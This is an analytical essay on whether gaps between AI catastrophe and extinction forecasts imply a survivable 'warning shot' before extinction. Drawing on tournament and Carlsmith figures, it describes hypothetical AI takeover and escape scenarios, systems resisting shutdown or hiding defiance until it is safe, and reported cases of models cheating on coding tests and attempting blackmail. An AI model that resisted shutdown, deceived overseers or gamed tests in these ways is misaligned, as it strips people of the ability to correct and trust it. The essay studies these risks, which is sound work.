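# Inferring AI warning shots from the gap between catastrophe and extinction forecasts

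## The forecasts, the inference and what it assumes

Forecasters who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually rate it several times as likely to kill a large part of humanity as to kill all of it. In 2022, about thirty AI experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. Their median forecasts were a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published both figures in a summary of the tournament's AI forecasts.

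Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, use "warning shot" to mean a lesser AI disaster that comes before the worst one and that people learn from. Some readers take comfort from the difference between the two percentages, reasoning that if most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, a warning shot will probably come first. The percentages support that conclusion only with further claims about the order of events, what a disaster would reveal and how people would behave afterwards.

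### What the two forecasts count

By the tournament's definition, an AI catastrophe happens if AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, measured against the population when those five years began. At today's population, that threshold is over 800 million deaths. For AI extinction, AI had to cause human extinction or reduce the world population below 5,000.

An AI that killed everyone in a month, or in four years, would also have killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so a consistent forecaster counts every extinction of that speed in both answers. Almost all slower extinctions belong in both answers too. If AI never killed more than a tenth of humanity in any five-year period, about a fifth of today's population would still be alive after the fifteen or so periods left before 2100 (0.9 to the fifteenth power is 0.21), before counting any births. The exception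 is a decline in which AI does not cause the deaths, for instance one in which AI somehow ended births and the last generation died of old age.

The 12% catastrophe forecast therefore includes practically all of the 3% extinction forecast. The remaining 9 percentage points are the probability of an AI catastrophe that does not end in extinction by 2100. They make up three quarters of the experts' catastrophe probability, at least if we treat the two medians as one person's forecasts.

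The tournament also recruited superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Their medians were lower and proportionally further apart, at 2.13% and 0.38%. Their record does not establish whose AI forecasts are more accurate, because the institute's later paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers.

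Other forecasts also show a gap, though its size depends heavily on the lower threshold. Hadshar lists several. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a 3.99% chance of an AI failure that cuts the population by more than a tenth by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put about 14% on AI systems seeking power in ways that do great harm by 2070 (for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage), and 5% on existential catastrophe. An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had no gap from which to infer warning shots, at least at the threshold it used. It gave a 5% chance both of a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and of extinction.

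### Four steps from the gap to reassurance

Written out in full, the inference runs like this:

1. Most of the probability of AI catastrophe lies outside extinction.
2. A survivable disaster will therefore probably come before any extinction.
3. That disaster will reveal the danger of extinction.
4. People will respond in time to prevent it.

People seldom state all four together, but the reasoning is common. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects the idea but says she has lost count of how often allies have told her that "we just have to hope for warning shots". Part of the reasoning also appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Some respondents expected warning events to bring protective rules before any AI disaster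 could kill a tenth of humanity.

The statement about probability is arithmetic, and it holds for any forecaster who thinks catastrophe is more than twice as likely as extinction. The other three are assumptions, and any of them could be false even if the rest were true.

The experts' forecasts don't establish whether a smaller disaster would come before extinction. In a hundred futures that match their numbers, twelve contain an AI catastrophe, and three of those twelve end in extinction. The percentages would be the same whether extinction in those three followed a smaller disaster or came without one. In the other nine, humanity is still alive in 2100. Lessons from the catastrophe may have prevented something worse in some of those nine, but they aren't available to people in the three futures that end in extinction.

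Some of the nine may not be survivable. A survivable disaster is a harmful AI event, of any size, after which enough people and institutions remain to respond. An event that killed 95% of humanity would fall inside the gap but would probably not meet that definition. According to Hadshar, the tournament teams' reasons for doubting extinction included the logistics of killing everyone and the millions of people who live so remotely that an AI would have little incentive to hunt them down. On that reasoning, a partial catastrophe and an extinction could be the same attack with different numbers of survivors, whereas the inference needs an early accident followed by a later, larger one.

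If a survivable disaster came first, its cause would determine how much anyone could learn from it about extinction. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to their book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) imagine a terrorist who uses AI to build a bioweapon that "decimates the population". In its old sense of killing one in ten, "decimates" almost exactly matches the tournament's threshold. AI companies might respond that the real danger was bad users, and ask for permission to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defence. They would have a point about the evidence, though not necessarily about the remedy, because a human's misuse of an obedient system reveals little about whether a more capable system would turn on people of its own accord.

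The cause might also stay hidden. Elmore imagines a case in which an AI that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators establish what happened, much of the public has lost interest. A real investigation might go faster, but the example shows why the number of deaths is a bad measure of how much people learn.

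Even when a disaster's lesson is clear, it helps only if people change what they do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically models the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the model, a limited disaster barely changes the race unless it alters the competitors' payoffs, for example by frightening governments into making developers liable for the harm they cause. The disaster speeds up the race under some beliefs about who will win and what winning brings. The model's players are idealised, and real governments have motives it leaves out, but hopeful accounts of warning shots usually skip the condition that the disaster must change the competitors' payoffs.

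Timing also matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more capable general AI, lists the conditions for an event to produce an effective response in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026). The event must come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people, appear to be caused by AI, and turn people against further AI development rather than towards it. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready. The post's example of bad timing is a severe pandemic created with AI's help, which could leave society too busy with the sick to govern AI while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

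Some of the 2026 respondents had already allowed for protective rules when they judged how likely a disaster on that scale was. If the experts behind the 3% figure did the same, their forecast already accounts for whatever people will learn. Lowering it further because "we will get a warning first" would count the same response twice.

### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is a survivable AI event that makes people take the risk of a far worse one more seriously, whether or not they then act well. Writers disagree about how bad the event has to be.

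*What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on the AI risk reference site AISafety.info, credits Paul Christiano with the first use of the phrase in AI safety writing. The phrase does appear in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how advanced AI might slip out of human control. Christiano used it as ordinary English, without defining it, so it is hard to be sure that nobody in the field had used it earlier.

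In the essay, Christiano expected AI systems to fail badly occasionally. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being switched off. People would understand the general problem, but they would struggle to measure the danger and might balk at the cost of reducing it, so they might do too little until "a clear warning shot" came. Christiano added that if people were good at catching small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

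That is nearly the opposite of the reassuring inference. Competent repair of small faults could prevent the medium-sized disasters that would have persuaded people to deal with the underlying problem, without preventing the unrecoverable one. Later writers have made the idea sound more hopeful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* says it is commonly predicted that a "Chernobyl moment" will set off global cooperation, and cites Christiano's 2019 *What failure looks like*, which makes no such prediction.

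Since then the term has taken on several meanings. In the narrow sense, a warning shot is a real disaster, with consequences such as mass death, that stops short of extinction. In the wide sense, it is any AI event that raises concern. AISafety.info illustrates the difference with an AI that tries to break out of its safeguards and is caught before it does any harm, which is a warning shot only in the wide sense. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* is also closer to the wide sense when it urges the field to prepare for "partial or ambiguous signals before catastrophe".

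The essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), goes further and excludes disasters altogether. When soldiers at a checkpoint fire a warning shot, nobody gets hurt; if somebody does, it was a shooting. Gwern also objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. One person took the threats as an early sign of dangerous AI, and another took them as a bug that engineers would soon patch. Someone who promises to worry once a warning shot arrives has therefore promised only to worry once something convinces them. The objection is a good reason to judge the event separately from the reaction, and to establish what happened before asking who changed their mind.

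Whether a warning will come first depends on what counts as one. If only a catastrophe on the tournament's scale counts, the AI experts' forecast leaves an 88% chance that none occurs by 2100. If any alarming behaviour counts, there have been warnings for years, and they have settled very little about whether AI will cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares list models that cheated on coding problems and models that attempted blackmail in laboratory tests, and they describe humanity's response as "a collective shrug". They doubt that harm will grow in proportion to capability, with an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence destroying a tenth of the planet, and they hold that a superintelligence itself would give no warning.

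Much of the inference's appeal comes from switching between these meanings. A warning seems nearly certain if small incidents count, and impossible to ignore if it is a vast disaster, but no single event need be both nearly certain and impossible to ignore. Forecasters have only recently begun to forecast events in the lower part of the enormous range between a laboratory incident and the death of a tenth of humanity. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

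A disaster that kills over 800 million people is a poor warning, because it is one of the things a warning ought to prevent. Disasters that people could bear and learn from fall far below the thresholds in the tournament's questions.

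## The 2022 tournament: what a 12% and a 3% forecast do and do not imply

The experts' two figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Before then, probabilities for the ways humanity might end came from scattered surveys, each with its own definitions, and from the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the motive for the tournament in episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that after COVID-19 struck, some people claimed to have predicted that kind of catastrophe, and he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks.

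### How the tournament worked

Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though a table in the same post lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change.

In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. In the second, the organisers formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, whose members discussed the questions and revised their answers. In the third, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe,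 reports that the tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction.

A prize for accurate forecasts about 2100 is unlikely to motivate people in 2022, because they would wait 78 years for it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued a few months before the tournament that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say and scored better the closer they came. Karger described an experiment that provides some evidence that this works. In it, 1,500 members of the public answered short-range forecasting questions. A third were unpaid, a third were paid for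 accuracy, and a third were paid for matching a group of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group.

The 12% and the 3% are medians of probabilities that participants gave without payment. Participants made the rewarded predictions, which were about other people, separately, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute's report mainly uses the unpaid answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left neither side materially closer to the other's view. The medians are therefore close to the opinions participants held before the tournament.

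### What the expert pair fixes

If one person held both of the experts' median forecasts, that person would see a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe without extinction by 2100.

The inference about warning shots depends on *x*, the probability that a survivable AI catastrophe happens *and* extinction follows it. Neither forecast gives this probability. The catastrophe has to be a separate, earlier event. Any extinction kills a tenth of humanity before it kills everyone, but if the rest die within days, the first deaths are no use as a warning. Since *x* is part of the 3% probability of extinction, it can be anywhere from 0% to 3%. The share of extinctions preceded by a separate catastrophe is *x* divided by 3%, so the forecasts allow any share from none to all.

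Two imagined worlds with identical forecasts illustrate the extremes. In the ambush world, nine of every hundred futures contain an AI catastrophe from which humanity recovers. In three others, an AI that has never visibly harmed anyone kills everybody within weeks. In the escalation world, twelve of every hundred futures contain a catastrophe that humanity survives. In nine of those twelve, nothing worse ever happens. In the other three, the survivors rebuild and resume developing AI, and a later system kills them all.

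| Out of 100 futures | Ambush world | Escalation world |
|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe by 2100 | 88 | 88 |
| Survivable catastrophe, no extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Survivable catastrophe, then extinction | 0 | 3 |
| Extinction with no earlier catastrophe | 3 | 0 |
| **Forecast of AI catastrophe** | 12% | 12% |
| **Forecast of AI extinction** | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of extinction after a survivable catastrophe | 0% | 25% |

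The escalation world is hard to find comforting, even though a warning always comes first. The questions asked what will actually happen, including how people respond, so in each of its three extinctions, people had already seen a catastrophe kill more than 800 million and still failed to prevent the next one. Survivors of the first catastrophe there face a one-in-four chance of extinction. In the ambush world, survivors of a catastrophe face no such risk, but extinction happens in other futures, without warning.

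A useful benchmark between the extremes is the case where extinction is just as likely after a survivable catastrophe as without one. Then *x* is about 0.3%, and fewer than one in ten extinctions has an earlier catastrophe, because catastrophes are uncommon. For half of all extinctions to have one, extinction must follow about one in seven survivable catastrophes, compared with about one in sixty of the futures that have no survivable catastrophe.

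Anyone who expects a catastrophe on this scale to come before extinction has thus assumed a strong link between the two. Such a link may well exist, since a civilisation careless enough to suffer one AI catastrophe might suffer another, and the same flaw in AI systems could cause both. But the tournament had no question about the link, and forecasters did not answer the conditional question directly until later.

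These limits apply only to disasters above the tournament's threshold. An AI accident that killed a million people would count in neither question, so the 12% and 3% forecasts are compatible with any probability of such an accident.

Treating the two medians as one opinion was also a simplification. Suppose one expert gives 12% for catastrophe and 11% for extinction, a second gives 4% and 3%, and a third gives 30% and 1%. Their medians are 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, just as in the tournament, but their individual gaps are 1, 1 and 29 percentage points. None of them believes the gap is 9 points, and two of the three think that most AI catastrophes would end in extinction.

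The real experts disagreed about as widely as that. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, reports that a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The upper quarter's forecasts for extinction were therefore at least as high as the group's median forecast for catastrophe. The two medians also come from slightly different groups, since thirty AI experts answered the catastrophe question and twenty-nine answered the one on extinction.

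### What the nine points contain

The published medians do not divide the 9% by cause. The 9% covers at least three different kinds of event, and survivors would learn very different things from each.

The most instructive catastrophe would be a failed takeover, in which AI systems try to break free of human control, kill more than a tenth of humanity and lose. The arguments Hadshar collected from the tournament teams include that humans would defend themselves and that an AI might need to succeed only once. The team that made the second argument offered it as a reason for worry, but it allows for earlier attempts that fail. Survivors of a failed attempt would know that AI systems can turn on people and would have some idea of how they did it. This knowledge would bear directly on the risk of extinction, provided investigators could tell that the AI had acted on its own.

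Other catastrophes would have little to do with takeover. The teams listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains among the ways AI could kill on this scale, and people could use AI for any of these. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris, that a forecaster may rate several risks highly because of the single belief that better AI will make biological or nuclear disaster more likely. Survivors of a war that began with an AI system's false alarm would learn a great deal about nuclear command, but less about whether a more capable AI would attack humanity unprompted. Some cases are mixed. One team argued that AI systems might fight each other for resources, with humans as collateral damage. Such a conflict would reveal something about both war and AI.

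The 9% also includes near-extinctions. An event that left 20,000 people alive in scattered settlements would not count as extinction, because the tournament's cut-off was 5,000 survivors. Those people would understand the danger of AI but would have no laboratories, governments or power grid to help them act on it. A takeover that succeeded but spared most of humanity would also fall inside the 9%, because the questions were only about deaths, not who was in charge afterwards. So would an extinction that was incomplete at the deadline, with a billion people dead by 2099 and the rest by 2104.

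If these three sorts were equally likely, a failed takeover, the most instructive kind of catastrophe, would account for 3 of the 9 points and be as likely as extinction. The equal split is hypothetical, and the real share of failed takeovers could be larger or smaller. But the comparison that matters for learning about extinction is between the 3% and the instructive part of the 9%, which the tournament did not measure.

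The teams doubted whether an AI could or would kill the last remote people, which suggests that near-extinctions should get a good deal of weight. These doubts lower the extinction forecast a great deal and the catastrophe forecast much less, because they concern the last stage of an attack. They have no bearing on whether a smaller disaster would happen years before the attack.

A forecaster could give the same answers as the median expert, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, while expecting no warning shot. She might see a 12% chance that AI will strike without warning and kill almost everyone in the world's cities and farmland, and a one-in-four chance that, if it does, it will go on to find and kill the remote survivors. The gap between her answers would reflect only the chance that AI fails to kill those survivors, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast that humanity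 will get a second try.

Many of the other reasons affect both forecasts. Someone who doubts that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive this century, or who trusts regulators to contain it, will lower both. Only a few reasons concern the order of events. Hadshar lists arguments that advanced AI would emerge suddenly, either by improving itself or because recent progress had already been abrupt, but none that it would not. A sudden arrival would leave less time for a lesser disaster to come first. A related argument was that people may get only a few attempts at alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, though more than one attempt still leaves some room to learn from a failure.

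### AI beside nuclear war and pathogens

The tournament asked the same pair of questions about other threats, so we can check whether AI's gap is unusual. Hadshar's table lists the superforecasters' medians for all of them. The last column here is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast, so a higher number means a smaller relative gap.

| Cause, with forecasts for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
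|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

AI has the smallest relative gap in the table between catastrophe and extinction forecasts. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. In their forecasts, a nuclear catastrophe is about 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction, while an AI catastrophe is between five and six times as likely as AI extinction. In the AI experts' forecasts, the ratio for AI is four.

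The share in the last column is also the highest possible chance that the first catastrophe from a given cause is itself the extinction. The chance is that high if no extinction has a separate, earlier catastrophe. By the superforecasters' numbers, the first nuclear catastrophe would therefore have at least a 98% chance of leaving survivors. For AI, the minimum is only 82%, or 75% by the experts' numbers. Survival is still likely, but the remaining risk is human extinction. People who base their idea of a warning on past epidemics or nuclear accidents are relying on threats with a much wider gap between catastrophe and extinction forecasts.

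A plausible reason for the difference is that an AI might have aims that give it cause to keep killing people after the first billion deaths. The teams thought that AI systems could have a reason to attack pre-emptively, to avoid being shut down, or could use up resources that humans need to live. A nuclear war, by contrast, stops when the combatants run out of missiles or the will to fire them, and a virus doesn't seek out the people it has missed. However, the argument about remote villages limits how far an AI would have reason to go.

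The comparison needs some care because the pathogen forecasts come from a separate survey after the tournament, without the months of debate. The organisers' funders worried that public discussion of pathogens could be dangerous. The table also divides one median by another, which has the same drawback as subtracting them. And the relative gap for AI is sensitive to whose forecasts one uses. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted what other people would say. In that top fifth, the median extinction forecast was 8% of the median catastrophe forecast among experts and about 5% among superforecasters, though these figures come from only five experts and sixteen superforecasters.

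The ratio between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts also depends on the date. Superforecasters' median forecasts for 2030 were 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction, which makes catastrophe a hundred times as likely. By 2100 it was less than six times as likely. This is the only pattern in the data that mildly favours the hope of a warning, since it suggests that an early catastrophe would very probably leave survivors. However, few people can tell probabilities this small apart with any confidence.

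### How far to trust the numbers

Opinions of the tournament differ. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats its forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophe, though it adds that they may be wrong. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind but says governments should ignore the result. The essay argues that people can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and the record of smaller impacts. It considers the forecasts of AI extinction guesses because they have neither past cases nor a working theory to draw on.

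The tournament's forecasts of extinction from non-human causes fit that view rather well. Experts and superforecasters had something to calculate from, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two groups' forecasts were virtually identical, at around 0.004%. Their median forecasts of extinction from AI, however, differ by a factor of eight.

The format of the question may have affected the answers. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a test the institute ran on members of the public. When it asked them for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell about a millionfold. The likely explanation is anchoring, the habit of staying close to whatever number comes to mind first. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that tournament participants were probably less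 susceptible, since most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems fair. Superforecasters gave 0.0018% for natural pathogens, so the percentage format did not keep them near 1%, though nobody ran the same test on the experts.

Errors of this kind matter more for the gap than for either forecast alone, because extinction is the rarer event. The critical essay imagines two forecasters, one who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing from their scores that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another. Suppose the true chance of AI catastrophe were 4% and of extinction 0.1%. The second forecaster would report 4% and 1%, so extinction would appear to be a quarter as likely as catastrophe when it was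 really a fortieth as likely. The experts' ratio is also a quarter, and it may be right, but no track record could reveal the mistake if it were wrong.

The essay also points out that the tournament's published medians can anchor later forecasts of AI risk. If a later group forecasts about 3%, its agreement with the 2022 experts is weaker support for that estimate than it looks.

The choice of experts is another weakness. Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 500 people applied, and the organisers chose those with relevant expertise who were willing to spend four months on the project. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many members of this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good,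 worry about extinction from AI, so the choice of sample may well have raised the experts' forecasts. But it does not explain AI's small relative gap well, because the superforecasters had far fewer ties to the movement and their extinction forecast was still 18% of their catastrophe forecast.

Participants who rated one risk highly also tended to rate the others highly. Karger thinks this is because people have a general belief about how fragile the world is, which affects how they judge every threat. If so, the AI forecasts partly reflect beliefs about how fragile civilisation is. A person who thinks societies break easily will expect more catastrophes, and may also expect more of them to end in extinction.

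Participants' effort was uneven. Another commenter beneath the announcement puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One participant recalled spending about ninety minutes on one early forecast, then losing motivation because replies were slow and other people's notes seemed hasty. Karger followed the discussions online and found some excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He doubts that more effort would have changed much. The people who stayed to the end hardly changed their forecasts, and in a smaller follow-up study participants spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and still barely converged.

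The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school-age mathematicians. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Institute's summary of the results. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, although the groups' medians did better than individuals.

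Forecasters who misjudged the pace of AI did not necessarily misjudge its dangers. As the previous section noted, accuracy on the short-range questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. But the forecasts of extinction did depend on when advanced AI would arrive. When the organisers asked participants in a later survey to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without the assumption. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. The starting figures are lower than the headline ones because fewer people answered this survey. The survey's wording also did not specify that AI had to be the cause of extinction.

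By the participants' own reasoning, faster progress means the 2022 extinction forecasts are probably too low. Its effect on the gap between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts is harder to judge, because there are no matching figures for catastrophe. The experts expected advanced AI in about 2046 and the superforecasters in about 2060. If it arrives much earlier, a survivable catastrophe could come only a few years before a system capable of killing everyone, leaving the survivors less time to prevent extinction.

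## Forecasts that ask whether a lesser disaster becomes the worst one

The tournament's questions left open how often a survivable AI disaster would lead to extinction. Two other sets of forecasts cover a roughly similar escalation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a 40% chance that AI failures costing over a trillion dollars would grow until humanity permanently lost power. In about mid-2026, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the human population by 95% or more. Neither figure is the probability that people would ignore a warning.

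### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith split the risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worried that faulty objectives would lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

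The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) published the median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The running totals below come from multiplying down each column.

| By 2070, assuming the rows above | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
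|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
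| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith based the first 65% on his own forecast of AI progress. He expected strong incentives to build AI that can plan and understand the world, because much of the work people want from AI seems to need both. He was less sure about safety. Developers select systems by how they behave in training and don't directly control their underlying objectives, but they have fifty years to improve their methods, and they should find many problems in testing before release.

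The trillion-dollar failure is the lesser disaster in this chain. For comparison, Carlsmith cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States alone. Societies have survived costlier disasters, and a trillion dollars in damage is a far lower threshold than the tournament's 800 million deaths.

Carlsmith's worst outcome also differs from the tournament's. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity, so people could survive one. By his estimates, about 8 of the 13.5 percentage points are futures in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage but humanity keeps or regains control, which is where one would look for a warning shot.

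### Why the step got 40%

Carlsmith argues directly for the 40% in only a few sentences. Damage equal to six Hurricane Katrinas falls far short of disempowering everyone, particularly if AI improves slowly. But a world that has let failures grow that large is already in serious trouble, and he was far from certain that it would then bring them under control.

He argues this at greater length in a chapter on correction, his word for noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. Correction is easy when a laboratory catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

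Several things would help people contain a power-seeking system. It may need computing power, money and human labour, and it would compete for them with people who have AI tools of their own, and perhaps with other misaligned systems. A frightening failure could also lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans. Carlsmith's precedents include the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents and the avoidance of human cloning. He thought it plausible that AI systems would steal money or seize infrastructure on a growing scale and that people would still contain them.

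However, correction can fail even when everyone sees the problem. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect. Safer methods may cost more or produce weaker systems, so that cautious developers fall behind reckless ones. If AI is improving very fast, a system too capable to stop may soon follow the first serious failure. Carlsmith compares the difficulty of correction to that of climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, although scientists had begun to agree about it in the 1980s.

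A lesser disaster might make the worst one more likely. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could behave well while defiance is too risky, then defy people openly once the failures of other systems have disrupted society enough to improve its chances. People might learn a lot from those failures and still end up in a weaker position.

Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean events much smaller than a trillion-dollar failure, in which people notice and correct power-seeking by fairly weak systems, sometimes in tests designed to provoke it. He expected a good number of these to come first, and he gave the trillion-dollar failure only a 65% chance partly because people might respond to them well. If that failure happens anyway, the response was inadequate. The 40% therefore applies to a world that has probably already had warnings and mishandled them, which makes it a poor guide to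 what would follow the first alarming event.

### One takeover or two disasters

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that some of the same power-seeking that did the damage goes on to disempower humanity. The damage need not stop first, so a single takeover can satisfy the premise.

Suppose an AI system that runs one company's data centres starts seizing others on a Monday. The damage passes a trillion dollars on Thursday, at an early stage of a takeover that within a month leaves no government able to act without the system's consent.

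In another scenario, AI trading systems wreck the banks of several countries in 2040. People shut the systems down, hold inquiries and pass laws, but in 2055 another company's AI takes over. The bank failures were separate from the takeover, and people had fifteen years to learn from them.

The damage could also come from hundreds of thefts and acts of sabotage over twenty years, none large enough to hold the public's attention. These would still count toward Carlsmith's threshold, because it applies to the damage AI systems do collectively.

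For the purpose of learning, a disaster counts as separate if it ends and leaves people free to investigate it and change what they do. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking AI would work against people's efforts to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. People investigating during a takeover would face the AI's opposition and might depend on computers it controls.

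Even a long interval is not enough if people have lost the power to act. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider scenarios in which humanity dies out immediately after an AI takeover and others in which it dies out later, for instance when the AI gains a new capability. They expect a takeover to be irreversible. If they are right, people could live for fifty years after the takeover and understand the danger, yet be unable to prevent extinction.

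Carlsmith did not divide his 40% between single takeovers and separate disasters. If single takeovers made up nine tenths of that 40%, only about half a percentage point of his 5.4% would come from scenarios with an earlier disaster that people had a real chance to learn from.

### How far others disagreed

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. If the 13.5% had stayed the same, the 40% would have had to rise to at least 78%. He would more probably have raised several premises at once, so the change is little evidence about this step in particular.

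Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, also commissioned reviews of his report. Eleven reviewers estimated the probability of going from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. Their median was 50%, with answers from well under 1% to 95%. Nate Soares, who combined several premises into one, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% was "much too low". Part of his objection was that a failure could do enormous harm and still be correctable only within a narrow range of AI capability. The world may pass through that range quickly if AI progress is fast.

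An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave only a 10% chance of the trillion-dollar failure, but a 90% chance that such a failure would grow into disempowerment. This reviewer was optimistic that warning shots and the responses to them would prevent large failures. The two estimates are consistent, because if people reliably correct small failures, those that still reach a trillion dollars are likely to be the ones nobody can correct. So someone with a lot of faith in warnings can still forecast a very small relative gap between the lesser disaster and the worst one.

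The superforecasters' relative gap was much larger. They put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 10.4%, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%, but their probability that such damage would grow into permanent disempowerment was an eighth of his. They also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. He lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and their record is less proven on long-range questions.

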